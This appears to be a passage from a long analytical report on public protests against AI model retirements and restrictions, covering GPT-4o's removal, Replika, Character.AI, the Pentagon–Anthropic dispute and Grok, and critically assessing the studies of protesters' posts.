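OpenAI has again cited low usage in response to the protest over ChatGPT's older voice modes, saying that nearly all users have already switched to the newer Live mode, which will be the only voice mode on every subscription plan. TechRadar's *'I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me'* describes the objectors, who complained on Reddit and X, as a small but vocal group.

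OpenAI planned to remove Standard Voice in September 2025 but kept it after users complained. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI tried again the next year.

The clearest plea to keep Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a single 2026 post on the company's developer forum, *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*. The post repeats nearly all of the case made for GPT-4o and warns Google against the same "bait-and-switch" of encouraging people to rely on a model and then withdrawing it. It claims that many developers and heavy users want to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro but does not name or count them, and the campaign did not attract the large following that GPT-4o's did. The only reply was sympathetic to the need for notice and time to migrate, and recommended Google's feedback form as a more direct way to reach the people who decide.

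### Do concessions end a protest or feed it?

A concession may calm people by leaving them less to fight for. It may also convince them that a model has interests worth defending, or that protest works. Nobody has tested these possibilities against each other, so the evidence comes mostly from how past campaigns went and what people have written online.

The narrower protest over GPT-4o's second removal gives some support to the calming view, but many of the people who stopped protesting might have lost interest within six months anyway.

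In Reddit posts, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought the loss of their AI companion could be reversed kept asking for help and trying to repair it, while those who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship, accept the loss and move on. One user kept reloading saved conversations into a chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction.

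If that pattern holds generally, preserving a model's weights without letting anyone use the model could prolong grief, because the model still exists and might return. Some of GPT-4o's campaigners are in roughly this position. Letting subscribers keep using the model, as Anthropic did with Opus 3, avoids the problem as long as access lasts.

The study can't show that hope causes the persistence, because the most attached people may be both more hopeful and more persistent, and people who accept a loss probably stop posting about it. The researchers closely read about 800 posts, chosen from 86,551 that an AI model had flagged as possibly about an ending. Five-sixths of the flagged posts came from one community for Character.AI users. The paper's claim of more than 80,000 posts about endings is too high by its own checks. In a test on 500 posts, the AI model flagged 68, of which 27 were not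 about endings. The researchers read the same sample and found that 10% of the posts were about endings, which would mean about 31,000 in the whole collection.

The Decoder's headline about the Opus 3 newsletter criticized Anthropic, saying it "can't stop humanizing" its models. The worry is reasonable, because interviewing a model and publishing its essays encourages readers to think of the model as someone with wishes. Whether models have interests is disputed, but people can campaign on the belief that they do even if it is false.

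Anthropic's concessions did not satisfy its most committed critics. In *On Deprecations*, an earlier essay for Anima Labs, Tessera and Janus (2025) argued seven weeks after the November commitments that retiring models was still wrong. They kept that position when they revised the essay in April 2026, after Anthropic had made its exception for Opus 3. They count a model as partly deprecated if users must go through a cumbersome approval process to reach it, so access by application might not satisfy them either. They also think that storing a model's weights does not preserve the relationships and communities that formed around it. Starlight made the group's case again in November 2026. But these writers have a settled view of how companies should treat models, so their persistence is a poor guide to how concessions affect ordinary users.

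Some users have treated a company's concession on one model as a standard for others. The petition *Save GPT-4o* cited Anthropic's promise about model weights in its demands to OpenAI. Before Claude Opus 4 retired in June 2026, one of its admirers wrote that unless it received the kind of care Opus 3 had, Anthropic's commitments would prove to be a sham. Two documents can't establish a trend, but they show how a company's generous treatment of one model can give users grounds to complain about the treatment of another.

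Tessera and Janus nearly agree with their opponents on one point. They argue that bringing a model back under pressure teaches only that "pressure is effective", which they consider a destabilising lesson. They also reject the argument that retirement usefully reminds people that "software is software" and that concern for models would give the models more power to press their own interests.

The two effects probably apply to different people. Continued access can satisfy users who mainly wanted more time or a familiar tool, while giving those who are already committed a precedent to cite. The kind of concession should matter too. Keeping Opus 3 available meets a user's practical complaint without implying anything about what the model wants. The newsletter implies a good deal about what the model wants but doesn't address that complaint. Anthropic did both for the same model, so the case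 can't show which one affected its admirers.

### Designing a gentler ending

Companies could also change how they retire a model or companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that no major companion platform has deliberately designed an ending, and that users get silence, an unexplained change or a standard corporate announcement. They don't oppose all endings, because some protect vulnerable users. Their proposals draw on grief research and self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel in control of their lives, capable, and connected to others.

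The first design is a companion that looks like a cloud, has few human traits, and has a fixed life cycle that users know about from the start. It is meant to prevent what psychologists call *ambiguous loss*, in which someone is neither fully present nor fully gone, as when a companion's personality changes overnight but its name stays the same.

According to the *dual process model* of grief, people who cope well alternate between facing a loss and getting on with the rest of their lives. The researchers therefore propose a companion that helps users set goals for personal growth and work on them in their relationships with other people. They are wary of memorials that keep people dwelling on the loss.

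In role-play with limits, users would rehearse situations in conversations that have clear boundaries and are labeled as fiction. The companion would also seem less human, because in the posts, the users who described their companions in the most human terms also expressed the most intense grief.

**Skills that outlast the companion.** When its life cycle ends, the companion would leave the user with social skills to take into human relationships.

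The researchers offer these designs for developers to discuss and did not test them on users. They also found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. This supports giving users time and control, but people may choose to leave only once they are ready, in which case their readiness explains the closure.

The greatest obstacle to these designs is probably commercial, because a companion that prepares its users to do without it is hard to sell by monthly subscription. Many campaigners would also object that the designs treat dependence on an AI companion as something to outgrow. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation* calls it paternalistic to describe the GPT-4o protests as unhealthy attachment. It argues that the remedy is to keep the model running, and that a kinder farewell would not address the problem.

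A known lifespan would be easier to apply to general-purpose models. Anthropic already publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. But these dates are in its developer documentation, which people who use the app for company are unlikely to read. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about four weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

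### The cases compared

| What the company withdrew | Form of protest | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soulmate app, September 2023 | Digital funerals | Unknown; 58 users answered Banks's survey | Closed |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, July 2025 | Funeral in San Francisco | More than 200 people | Not restored; Anthropic keeps the weights |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026 | Petitions, cancellations, vigil | 23,930 signatures on the largest petition | Restored for six months, then removed |
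| Claude Opus 3, January 2026 | Appreciation from users, researchers and staff | No count | Still available to paying subscribers |
| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | Complaints from users | No count | Removed from ChatGPT |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2026 | Post on Google's developer forum | One post, one reply | Reply suggested the feedback form |
| ChatGPT's older voice modes, announced November 2026 | Petition, posts on Reddit and X | "Small but vocal" | Due to end on 11 December 2026 |
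| GPT-5.6, announced November 2026 | Posts on X | No count | Due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 |

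## When companies or governments restrict a model in use

People who object to a restriction may be defending the model's earlier behavior, the company that makes it, or only their own access. If the company imposed the restriction, it is the obvious target for their anger. If a government did, users and the company have both lost something and might take the same side. That alliance would be closer to a faction than the campaign for GPT-4o was. The cases from 2023 to 2026 only partly fit this contrast.

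### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika is an app in which people talk to an AI companion that they can treat as a friend, partner or spouse. Until February 2023, paying subscribers could also exchange sexual messages with it, a feature called erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the feature's removal. On 3 February the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and, without warning users, removed erotic role-play everywhere. Companions that used to reciprocate sexual messages now replied "let's change the subject".

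Users wrote on Reddit and Discord about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika's parent company, Luka, let everyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version. Like OpenAI in August 2025, Luka restored access for only some of its users.

Users defending their companions directed their anger at the company, Luka. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 in the weeks before the change to 321 in the weeks after. A regulator's order had led to the change, but users were reportedly unsure why it had happened. Luka also applied the change worldwide, although the order concerned only Italians' data, so users elsewhere had good reason to blame the company.

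### Is it still the same companion?

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to *identity discontinuity*, a user's sense that, after an update, the companion is no longer the one they knew. The idea comes from research on how people judge whether a person is still the same. In those studies, people judged that a change in someone's morality or personality disrupted their identity more than a change in their memories or desires.

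To see how users reacted to the real update, the researchers used software to classify the sentiment of 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the update, the number of posts rose from 93 to 374 a day. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022, so the season does not explain the change.

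The evidence for grief is weaker than the evidence for anger. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still fewer than one post in a hundred.

The same team tested in an experiment whether a change in the companion's character could produce such feelings. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion stayed the same, and others that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time with it. Half of each group also read that the company would let them return to the original. Everyone rated how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale.

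| Imagined update | No way back | Could return to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

In one experiment, the option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning for an AI companion that had turned cold, but by less than a quarter. The option increased mourning among people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference. Companies that plan to offer an old version alongside a new one should expect some of this suspicion. However, the experiment measured imagined feelings, and 77% of the people recruited had no subscription, so they probably had less invested than the Replika users who protested.

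Improvements can disturb people too. In another experiment, with 302 users, a companion whose only change was better language understanding scored 46 for identity discontinuity, against 18 for an unchanged one. Mourning rose only from 14 to 21, but it reached 40 when the improved companion could also fall in love with hundreds of other users at once. Evidently, people can accept that a companion has changed without grieving much if the change doesn't affect the relationship. This is a problem for companies that answer complaints about a lost model by pointing to its successor's abilities.

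Both experiments used imagined updates, but the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey that De Freitas's team carried out soon after Replika's actual change. Users who felt more strongly that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. The survey can't establish which came first, since distressed people may also be quicker to feel that a companion has changed.

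Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that some features matter more than others to a companion's identity, and that a shared history gives some of them more weight. The theory is about robots that live with people for years, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It would explain why a restriction can divide an app's users. The update removed much of what made Replika recognisable to someone whose relationship with it was sexual, while someone who used it to practise conversation may have noticed little.

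This attachment did not make people loyal to Luka. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various things if those things ceased to exist. The companion scored 64 out of 100, below a pet at 75 but well above a favourite brand at 47. Luka's chief executive had helped recruit the participants through the company's official channels, so they were probably fonder of the product than most users.

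### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 disruptions on 19 platforms from February 2023 to May 2026, including Replika's update. The list covers shutdowns, model changes, message limits and five restrictions on what users could say or receive, one of which was ChatGPT's router.

For 19 of the events, the researchers collected about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. Software estimated how many expressed anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and other kinds of distress. A statistical model projected each community's earlier trend forward, using communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for changes unrelated to companions. The estimated effect is the difference between the projected and measured levels of distress.

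After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% and stress by 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 12%, but the 95% interval for that estimate includes 0%. Disruptions that removed something the relationship depended on raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% and of loneliness by 35%, compared with milder ones. Do and colleagues put all five restrictions on conversation in this more serious group, although the app kept working in each case.

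The size of these effects is uncertain. The study included an event only if users had completely lost a companion or had visibly objected, so its average disruption is more controversial than the average update. With only nineteen events, it is also hard to separate the influence of several features. The figures describe a community's posts, which can become more anxious because anxious people post more often.

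The researchers' list of reasons makes it harder to separate company restrictions from government ones. They attributed 15 of the 30 disruptions to safety or regulation, including all five restrictions on conversation. Some of this pressure came from other companies. App store policies affected the companion apps SpicyChat and Chai, and Character.AI removed some characters after copyright claims. Users, however, deal with the app and can usually ask only its maker for a refund.

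### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI lets users create and talk to characters, including versions of video game heroes and celebrities. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with these characters. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported several lawsuits alleging that the company had endangered children. One followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also cites growing pressure from lawmakers.

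The company gave younger users four weeks to adjust. It first limited their conversations to two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November. It also promised under-18s a separate experience. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, tells parents that the limit has applied since that date.

Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's age limit, though the plan for checking ages raised doubts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Many of the users it affected took it badly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, drawing mostly on material from a Character.AI community, found that after both safety measures and shutdowns, users reported grief comparable to losing a person. These users wanted their characters and access back, and had little reason to defend a company that had just excluded them.

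Minors were also badly placed to organise. They cannot vote, many depend on their parents to pay for things, and in this dispute some parents were suing the company. Adults, who had the most influence, kept their access and so did not share the grievance. OpenAI's second removal of GPT-4o had a similar effect, since by then many of the people who had protested in August 2025 stood to lose little from it.

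Lobbying against a bill on companion chatbots would be stronger evidence of a user constituency than posts expressing distress, because it takes effort and means opposing identifiable people, some of them bereaved parents. It would also put users on the same side as the companies. The studies of Replika and of the 30 disruptions cannot show how often users lobby this way, because they measured what people wrote on Reddit, not whether they contacted legislators. Campaigners for GPT-4o did approach the US Senate, but they asked it to investigate OpenAI, the model's maker.

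### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove terms that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday, 27 February, to agree. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label that keeps federal contractors from using a supplier.

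Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreed to red lines similar to Anthropic's. If so, the two companies' terms differed less than the public reaction suggested, and many people were probably reacting to how OpenAI stepped in.

Users reacted quickly, and Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States on Saturday and the top app across all phone systems on Monday, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the research firm Sensor Tower, reports that Claude had never before passed ChatGPT in US phone downloads. By the end of the week, Anthropic was reporting more than a million sign-ups a day, and Claude led the AI apps in Apple's store in over 20 countries.

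OpenAI lost some users at the same time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* cites Sensor Tower's US figures for the day after the announcement. People uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the earlier rate and one-star reviews rose by 775%, but downloads fell by only 13%. An Instagram account called quitGPT gained about 10,000 followers, by its operator's count. A Reddit post about the contract received 30,000 upvotes, more than the number of signatures on the largest petition for GPT-4o, though upvoting takes less effort than signing a petition.

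The dispute does not account for all of Claude's rise. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* notes that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's store before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and had been in the top ten since. The ranking reflects new downloads, not total use, which favours an app that most people do not yet have. But the advertisements cannot explain why so many people uninstalled ChatGPT on one particular day.

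Most of Claude's new supporters were not at risk of losing access, because the order applied only to government agencies. Many of those who signed up that week were probably not attached to the model, since they were only now trying it. They were supporting Anthropic's conduct, or opposing the government's or OpenAI's. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) called it a "category error" to use the supply chain label against an American firm for keeping its safeguards, an objection that people who had never used Claude could share.

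Organisations that stood to lose by using Claude were less loyal than users who risked nothing by supporting it. Fortune reported that Anthropic was losing big partnerships with defence contractors. In Hirschman's terms, these customers chose exit, since they could have lost their government business by staying with Anthropic.

Even so, people in this episode took one AI company's side against another, a feature of a faction that the campaign for GPT-4o lacked. They may have done so in two disputes, first over advertising and then over military use. To count as a faction, the same people would have to have taken part in both disputes and given something up, and download figures don't show that they did either. Installing a free app and deleting another takes a minute, and many people may have returned to ChatGPT by the summer.

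The support did not change the government's decision that week. The Pentagon had made the designation official by 6 March, after the surge in downloads. Anthropic had already promised to challenge it in court.

### Grok and the sexualised images

Governments had acted against another chatbot, Grok, a few weeks earlier, for nearly the opposite reason. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and built it into his social network, X. Its image generator, added in 2025, had a "spicy" mode for adult content, and people used Grok to produce sexual images of women and children without their consent.

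Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January 2026, becoming the first country to do so, according to Nangoy (2026) in *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*. Malaysia followed the same weekend (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The Malaysian regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards. It called the block "preventive and proportionate" and said it would remain until effective safeguards were in place (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

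Britain left Grok available but investigated X. Ofcom (2026), the country's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had met its duty to protect people from illegal content. Three days later, X said it had taken measures to stop people using the Grok account on X to create intimate images of others. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation.

The two blocks affected everyone in Indonesia and Malaysia who used Grok, including people who had never made such an image. Those people had their own complaint because, unlike Claude's admirers, they had lost access to the chatbot. The official steps don't show how many of them sided with xAI. But the dispute gave them a poor cause to organise around, because defending the restricted feature meant defending images that had harmed real people. A user who only wanted the chatbot back could have blamed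 xAI as easily as the regulator, since the company could end Malaysia's block by adding safeguards.

### Where the contrast fails

Users of Replika and Character.AI turned against the companies over restrictions, even though governments, courts and lawmakers had pressed both companies to act. Users blamed the party that carried out the change, which gives companies some influence over where the anger goes. A company might persuade users to direct their complaints at the government if it says clearly which regulator required a limit and applies that limit only where the law requires it. Luka, which makes Replika, did neither, and its users asked for refunds.

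Anthropic also imposed a restriction when it limited a very large customer's military use of its models. The customer objected, but much of the public applauded the limits. People do not automatically resent a company for restricting its model, especially when the restriction affects someone else.

Sympathy for a model's maker seems to depend more on why a government acted than on the fact that it acted. The US government punished Anthropic for keeping safeguards, while Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for lacking them. These actions probably did not win the two makers equal sympathy. The comparison is rough, because the cases also differ in country, company and politics, and there is no count of Grok's supporters to compare with Claude's downloads.

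A fuller test would need a government to take a model away from people already attached to it while its maker fights to keep it available. Replika's users were attached to it, but Luka complied with the regulator. Anthropic fought, but its consumer users lost nothing. Users in two countries lost access to Grok, but X announced changes within a week.

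## What the protesters said: studies of their posts

Two researchers have studied posts on X that carried the campaign's hashtag to learn why people defended GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the nine days around the first removal, while Wu studied eight months that included the second. Both found plenty of grief, but also many complaints about how OpenAI had treated its customers, which someone with no feelings for the model could share.

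### The first nine days

Lai collected the English posts with the hashtag #keep4o that X's search tool returned for 6 to 14 August 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two people read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13% of the posts showed instrumental dependency. In one of these, someone who had used GPT-4o as a creative partner called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27% showed relational attachment, including one in which a user whose companion was called Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Both themes appeared in 6.3% of the posts.

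The coders found none of the ten themes in 59% of the posts. For example, a post that only demands GPT-4o back may not show whether the user missed it as a tool or as a friend.

The 13% figure probably overstates how many people were writing about work. The coders marked productivity in only 55 posts, and reliance on the model for decisions in one. Lai's codebook also lists emotional bonding under instrumental dependency, but that theme has 325 posts, so the total of 192 cannot include it. At least 136 of the 192 "instrumental" posts must therefore have qualified only through "personal relevance", a theme that covers feeling validated and understood. Many readers would call such feelings relational.

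The relational figure has the opposite problem, because it leaves out at least some posts with the most common theme, treating the model as more than a tool. That theme appeared in 489 posts, but Lai counts only 402 posts as relational. Including all 489 would raise the relational share to at least 33%. Lai's distinction between two kinds of investment is useful, but the percentages depend heavily on where Lai draws the line.

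The two coders agreed on 95% of their decisions, but most themes were rare, so much of this was agreement that a theme was absent. Cohen's kappa averaged about 0.51, on a scale where 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

### Lost choice and claims of rights

Lai also proposed that private disappointment turned into a joint protest because users had lost a choice. The idea comes from the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of *psychological reactance*, which holds that when someone threatens or takes away a freedom people believe they have, they become motivated to get it back. They may defy the restriction, look for a way around it or recruit others to oppose it. They tend to resist more when someone openly forces a limit on them than when the same limit arises without anyone imposing it. On this theory, a user who hardly cared about GPT-4o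 could still be angry that OpenAI had removed the choice. One protester wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Lai tested the idea with software that searched the posts for listed phrases. It scored language about lost choice from 0 to 3. Level 1 covered sudden change ("without warning"), level 2 an explicit loss of choice ("no option") and level 3 coercion ("forced"). Separate lists identified claims about rights, such as "user control", and expressions of grief or attachment, such as "goodbye" and "soul".

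The software put 72 posts at level 2 or 3. About 22 of them, or 30.6%, also claimed rights. Among the other 1,410 posts, about 210 did so, or 14.9%. Dividing the first share by the second gives the *risk ratio*:

30.6% ÷ 14.9% = 2.05

Posts with explicit or coercive language about lost choice were about twice as likely to claim rights (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.97). For grief and attachment, the ratio was only 1.12. Lai takes this as a sign that losing a choice leads people to talk about rights in particular, and does not simply make them more emotional.

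Separating the two levels changes the picture.

| Language about lost choice | Posts | Claimed rights | Expressed grief or attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or sudden change only (0–1) | 1,410 | about 210 (14.9%) | 13.6% |
| Explicit loss of choice (2) | 41 | 6 (14.6%) | 17.1% |
| Coercion (3) | 31 | 16 (51.6%) | 12.9% |

People who wrote that they had no option claimed rights no more often than everyone else. The whole difference comes from the 31 most strongly worded posts. At the ordinary rate, about five of those would have included a rights claim, but 16 did, and those 11 extra posts are enough to double the ratio.

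Lai treats the apparent threshold at level 3 as suggestive. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap if 31 different people had written the 31 posts. But ten accounts wrote 28% of all the posts in the study, so one or two prolific users with a favourite phrase could account for much of the gap.

The word lists may also have created part of the link. Lai meant to keep the lists for lost choice and for rights separate, but the published examples overlap. "Removed without consent" is an example of coercive language and "consent" of a rights claim, so a post containing the first phrase could count as both.

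The lists also caught only about 12% of the posts that the human coders had judged explicit or coercive, which leaves roughly 300 such posts in the comparison group. Random misses would make the link look weaker than it is, but these were not random, because the software caught the bluntest wording and missed subtler complaints. The coders had judged every post by hand for both lost choice and rights, so a ratio calculated from their judgements would be a better test than the published one.

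The finding about grief is weaker still. Its confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 1.96, so the data are compatible with a negative link between lost choice and grief, almost no link, or a near doubling. They do not establish that lost choice affects talk of rights more than it affects grief.

Reactance remains a plausible explanation of the August protest, partly because OpenAI had removed the choice without notice. But people who already think of software in terms of consumer rights would also be more likely to describe the change as forced. The posts can't show whether the sense of being forced came before or after the thinking about rights.

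### Eight months of posts

Wu's collection contains 61,846 posts by 6,270 authors in 38 languages. Wu defined the categories and had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, apply them. Of the posts, 57,419 were clear enough to classify, and 48% of those contained at least one demand, with up to three demands per post.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Accountability from the company, such as an explanation or apology | 46% |
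| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to changes in the model's behaviour, including rerouting | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they use | 20% |
| An end to portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| A fairer transition or an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, including open weights | 4% |
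| Refunds or other compensation | 1% |

In more than half of the posts with a demand, users asked for something other than GPT-4o's return. This fits the campaign's timeline, since for most of those months subscribers could still select the model and were fighting over the router and OpenAI's assurances. Restoring GPT-4o would therefore have left many of the complaints unresolved.

Only 976 posts asked for open weights or any other lasting way to keep the model, although organisers had called for open weights since the first month. This small share suggests that ordinary supporters cared less about long-term preservation than organisers did. Interest may have grown after the study ended in March 2026, once the model was no longer in the app.

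Wu's 12% for rights and welfare includes posts about the moral status of AI, users' rights, digital sovereignty and respect for human relationships with AI. The share of posts concerned with GPT-4o's own interests must therefore be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

About 40% of the classifiable posts gave one or two reasons for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to what OpenAI had done. Of these posts, 37% cited trust and the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style of conversation, 29% users' rights and fair treatment, 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, and 25% wider public or ethical values. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. These figures make it hard to describe the protest as purely grief or purely a consumer dispute.

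The reasons also varied with the demand. Half of the posts that asked for more user control gave rights or fair treatment as a reason, while only 11% mentioned a trusted relationship. Among posts asking for access, the two reasons were equally common, at 25% each. The pattern fits Lai's view that talk of choice goes with talk of rights, but some of the match comes from Wu's definitions, which use "choice" and "consent" to help define both the demand for user control and the reason based on rights. Lai's word lists have the same weakness.

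The reliability of the percentages depends on how well GPT-4o mini applied the definitions, and Wu has published only preliminary checks. Five AI models and one person who had not helped to write the definitions each recoded the reasons given in the same 200 posts. On the six main reasons, agreement among the five models, measured by a version of kappa for several coders, ranged from 0.64 to 0.76. Adding the person lowered the range to 0.61–0.72. Agreement between the person and the majority of the models varied more, from 0.52 for personalised help to 0.80 for the lack of an equivalent replacement.

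Those are moderate to good scores for short, emotional, often ironic posts, but Wu has not yet run the same checks on the themes or the demands. The rough order of the demands is probably more reliable than the exact figures, and the four-point gap between accountability and access is too small to trust.

### Why protest instead of leaving?

ChatGPT users who disliked GPT-5 could have cancelled and gone to a competitor, but Lai found relatively few posts about doing so. Lai's explanation is that #Keep4o users saw their companions as inseparable from GPT-4o and from the company that ran it. If Rui exists only in GPT-4o, taking his chat history to another company doesn't save him, so the only option was to press OpenAI to bring the model back. In Banks's earlier study of Soulmate's closure, by contrast, some people tried to recreate a lost companion on another service because they thought it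 could be moved.

Lai calls this *platform-bound companionship* and considers it a risk in how companies govern AI. When a company builds an appealing character into a model nobody else can run, leaving the platform doesn't help the users most attached to that character. If the company retires the model, they feel both bereaved and wronged. Lai recommends giving them some form of exit, such as archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

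On this account, users can stay and protest without feeling loyalty to OpenAI in Hirschman's sense. They stay because only OpenAI can provide the model they want.

The hashtag is a poor source of evidence about people who left, though, because someone who had settled in with another chatbot had less reason to keep posting #keep4o. Wu's finding that only 2.3% of classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives has the same bias. Wu's rules also did not count a post announcing a cancellation or switch as a demand unless it asked for something else too, so the table of demands would not show a wave of departures.

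Interviews suggest that attached users do leave. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, mostly in romantic relationships, between October and December 2025. At least six had moved a companion from ChatGPT to another company's model or to one running on their own computer. Three of the six doubted that the companion's identity would fully survive. One accepted that the companion "would be a little bit different", and another found the companion much the same on Grok, but less poetic.

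This sample of thirteen volunteers from companion communities is too small and self-selected to show how common moving to another platform is. It does show that a strong attachment can survive the change, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found on Reddit. It also suggests that people can be bound to a platform to different degrees. Someone may prefer the companion on GPT-4o, protest to keep it there, and settle for a copy elsewhere if the protest fails.

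People with no such attachment also commonly stay with the same company. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source software projects replaced retired models. Of 2,236 replacements that named the new model, only 8% switched to a different company's model, while another 16% added a second company's model alongside the original company's. Projects that reported breakage after the retirement were no more likely to leave. Switching takes effort, and the same company usually recommends a successor. Some of GPT-4o's defenders probably stayed for similar reasons, so the fact that few left is weak evidence that their companions were bound to the platform.

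### People the hashtag leaves out

Both studies began with a hashtag that means "keep 4o", so people who welcomed GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, are almost entirely missing. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because it covers posts on any subject from a general Reddit forum about ChatGPT. An AI model labelled the topics. In the week after GPT-5's release, 27% of the forum's 4,898 posts were complaints about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30% of those complaints had an emotional side, such as grief or a bond with the chatbot.

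That is about 8% of everything people posted on the forum that week. Lai's 27% for relational attachment is based on a different definition, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the hashtag attracted the more attached users. In the forum as a whole, up to seven in ten complaints may have had no emotional side. This supports the view that the users who won GPT-4o's return in August 2025 were a much broader group than those who mourned it.

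Dai and colleagues also found that, over three years, 6.6% of posts about companionship included complaints that ChatGPT had recently got worse, compared with 1.0% of posts about using it for therapy. People who want help with a problem may be satisfied with any version that helps, while a companion has to stay recognisably the same. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so they don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole either.

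Lai's restriction to English may matter even more. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first two days after the removal, over 90% of them from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships. The gap could equally reflect who uses X in each country or which posts the search found, and Naito made the final decision on every post. But if the true gap is at least half as large, an English sample will underestimate how much of the worldwide protest was about attachment. Wu's study, which covers 38 languages, would allow a much better test.

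Naito argues that attachment shortens the time in which regulators can still change a model. The claim is a hypothesis, because the study measured how people wrote about losing GPT-4o, not what they thought of regulation.

Even among people who did post, a few wrote far more than the rest. More than half of Lai's 381 accounts posted only once, while the busiest posted 79 times. Finding attachment in 27% of posts therefore doesn't mean that 27% of the protesters felt it. Wu gives only the average, 9.9 posts per author. Lai's average was 3.9 even though most accounts posted once, so a small, very active group may have raised Wu's average too. Counting each author once would be a simple improvement to both studies.

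Researchers also can't tell from a post how sincere it is. Lai notes that people write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger. Many were also trying to change a decision, and 231 of the 598 replies in Lai's collection went to Altman. Someone pleading with a chief executive has a reason to sound desperate, though the distress could still be real. Lai also kept posts from organisations and automated accounts, to study the public conversation as it appeared.

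Protesters' posts about the newer models are evidence of how those models seemed to them. Testing whether GPT-4o's successors really were colder requires examining the models' replies, which *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to do. As its title indicates, the study disputes the usual account that the newer models were less empathetic. Users could still be right that they had lost something they valued, such as humour or spontaneity, even if they gave it the wrong name.

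### A constituency without the marks of a faction

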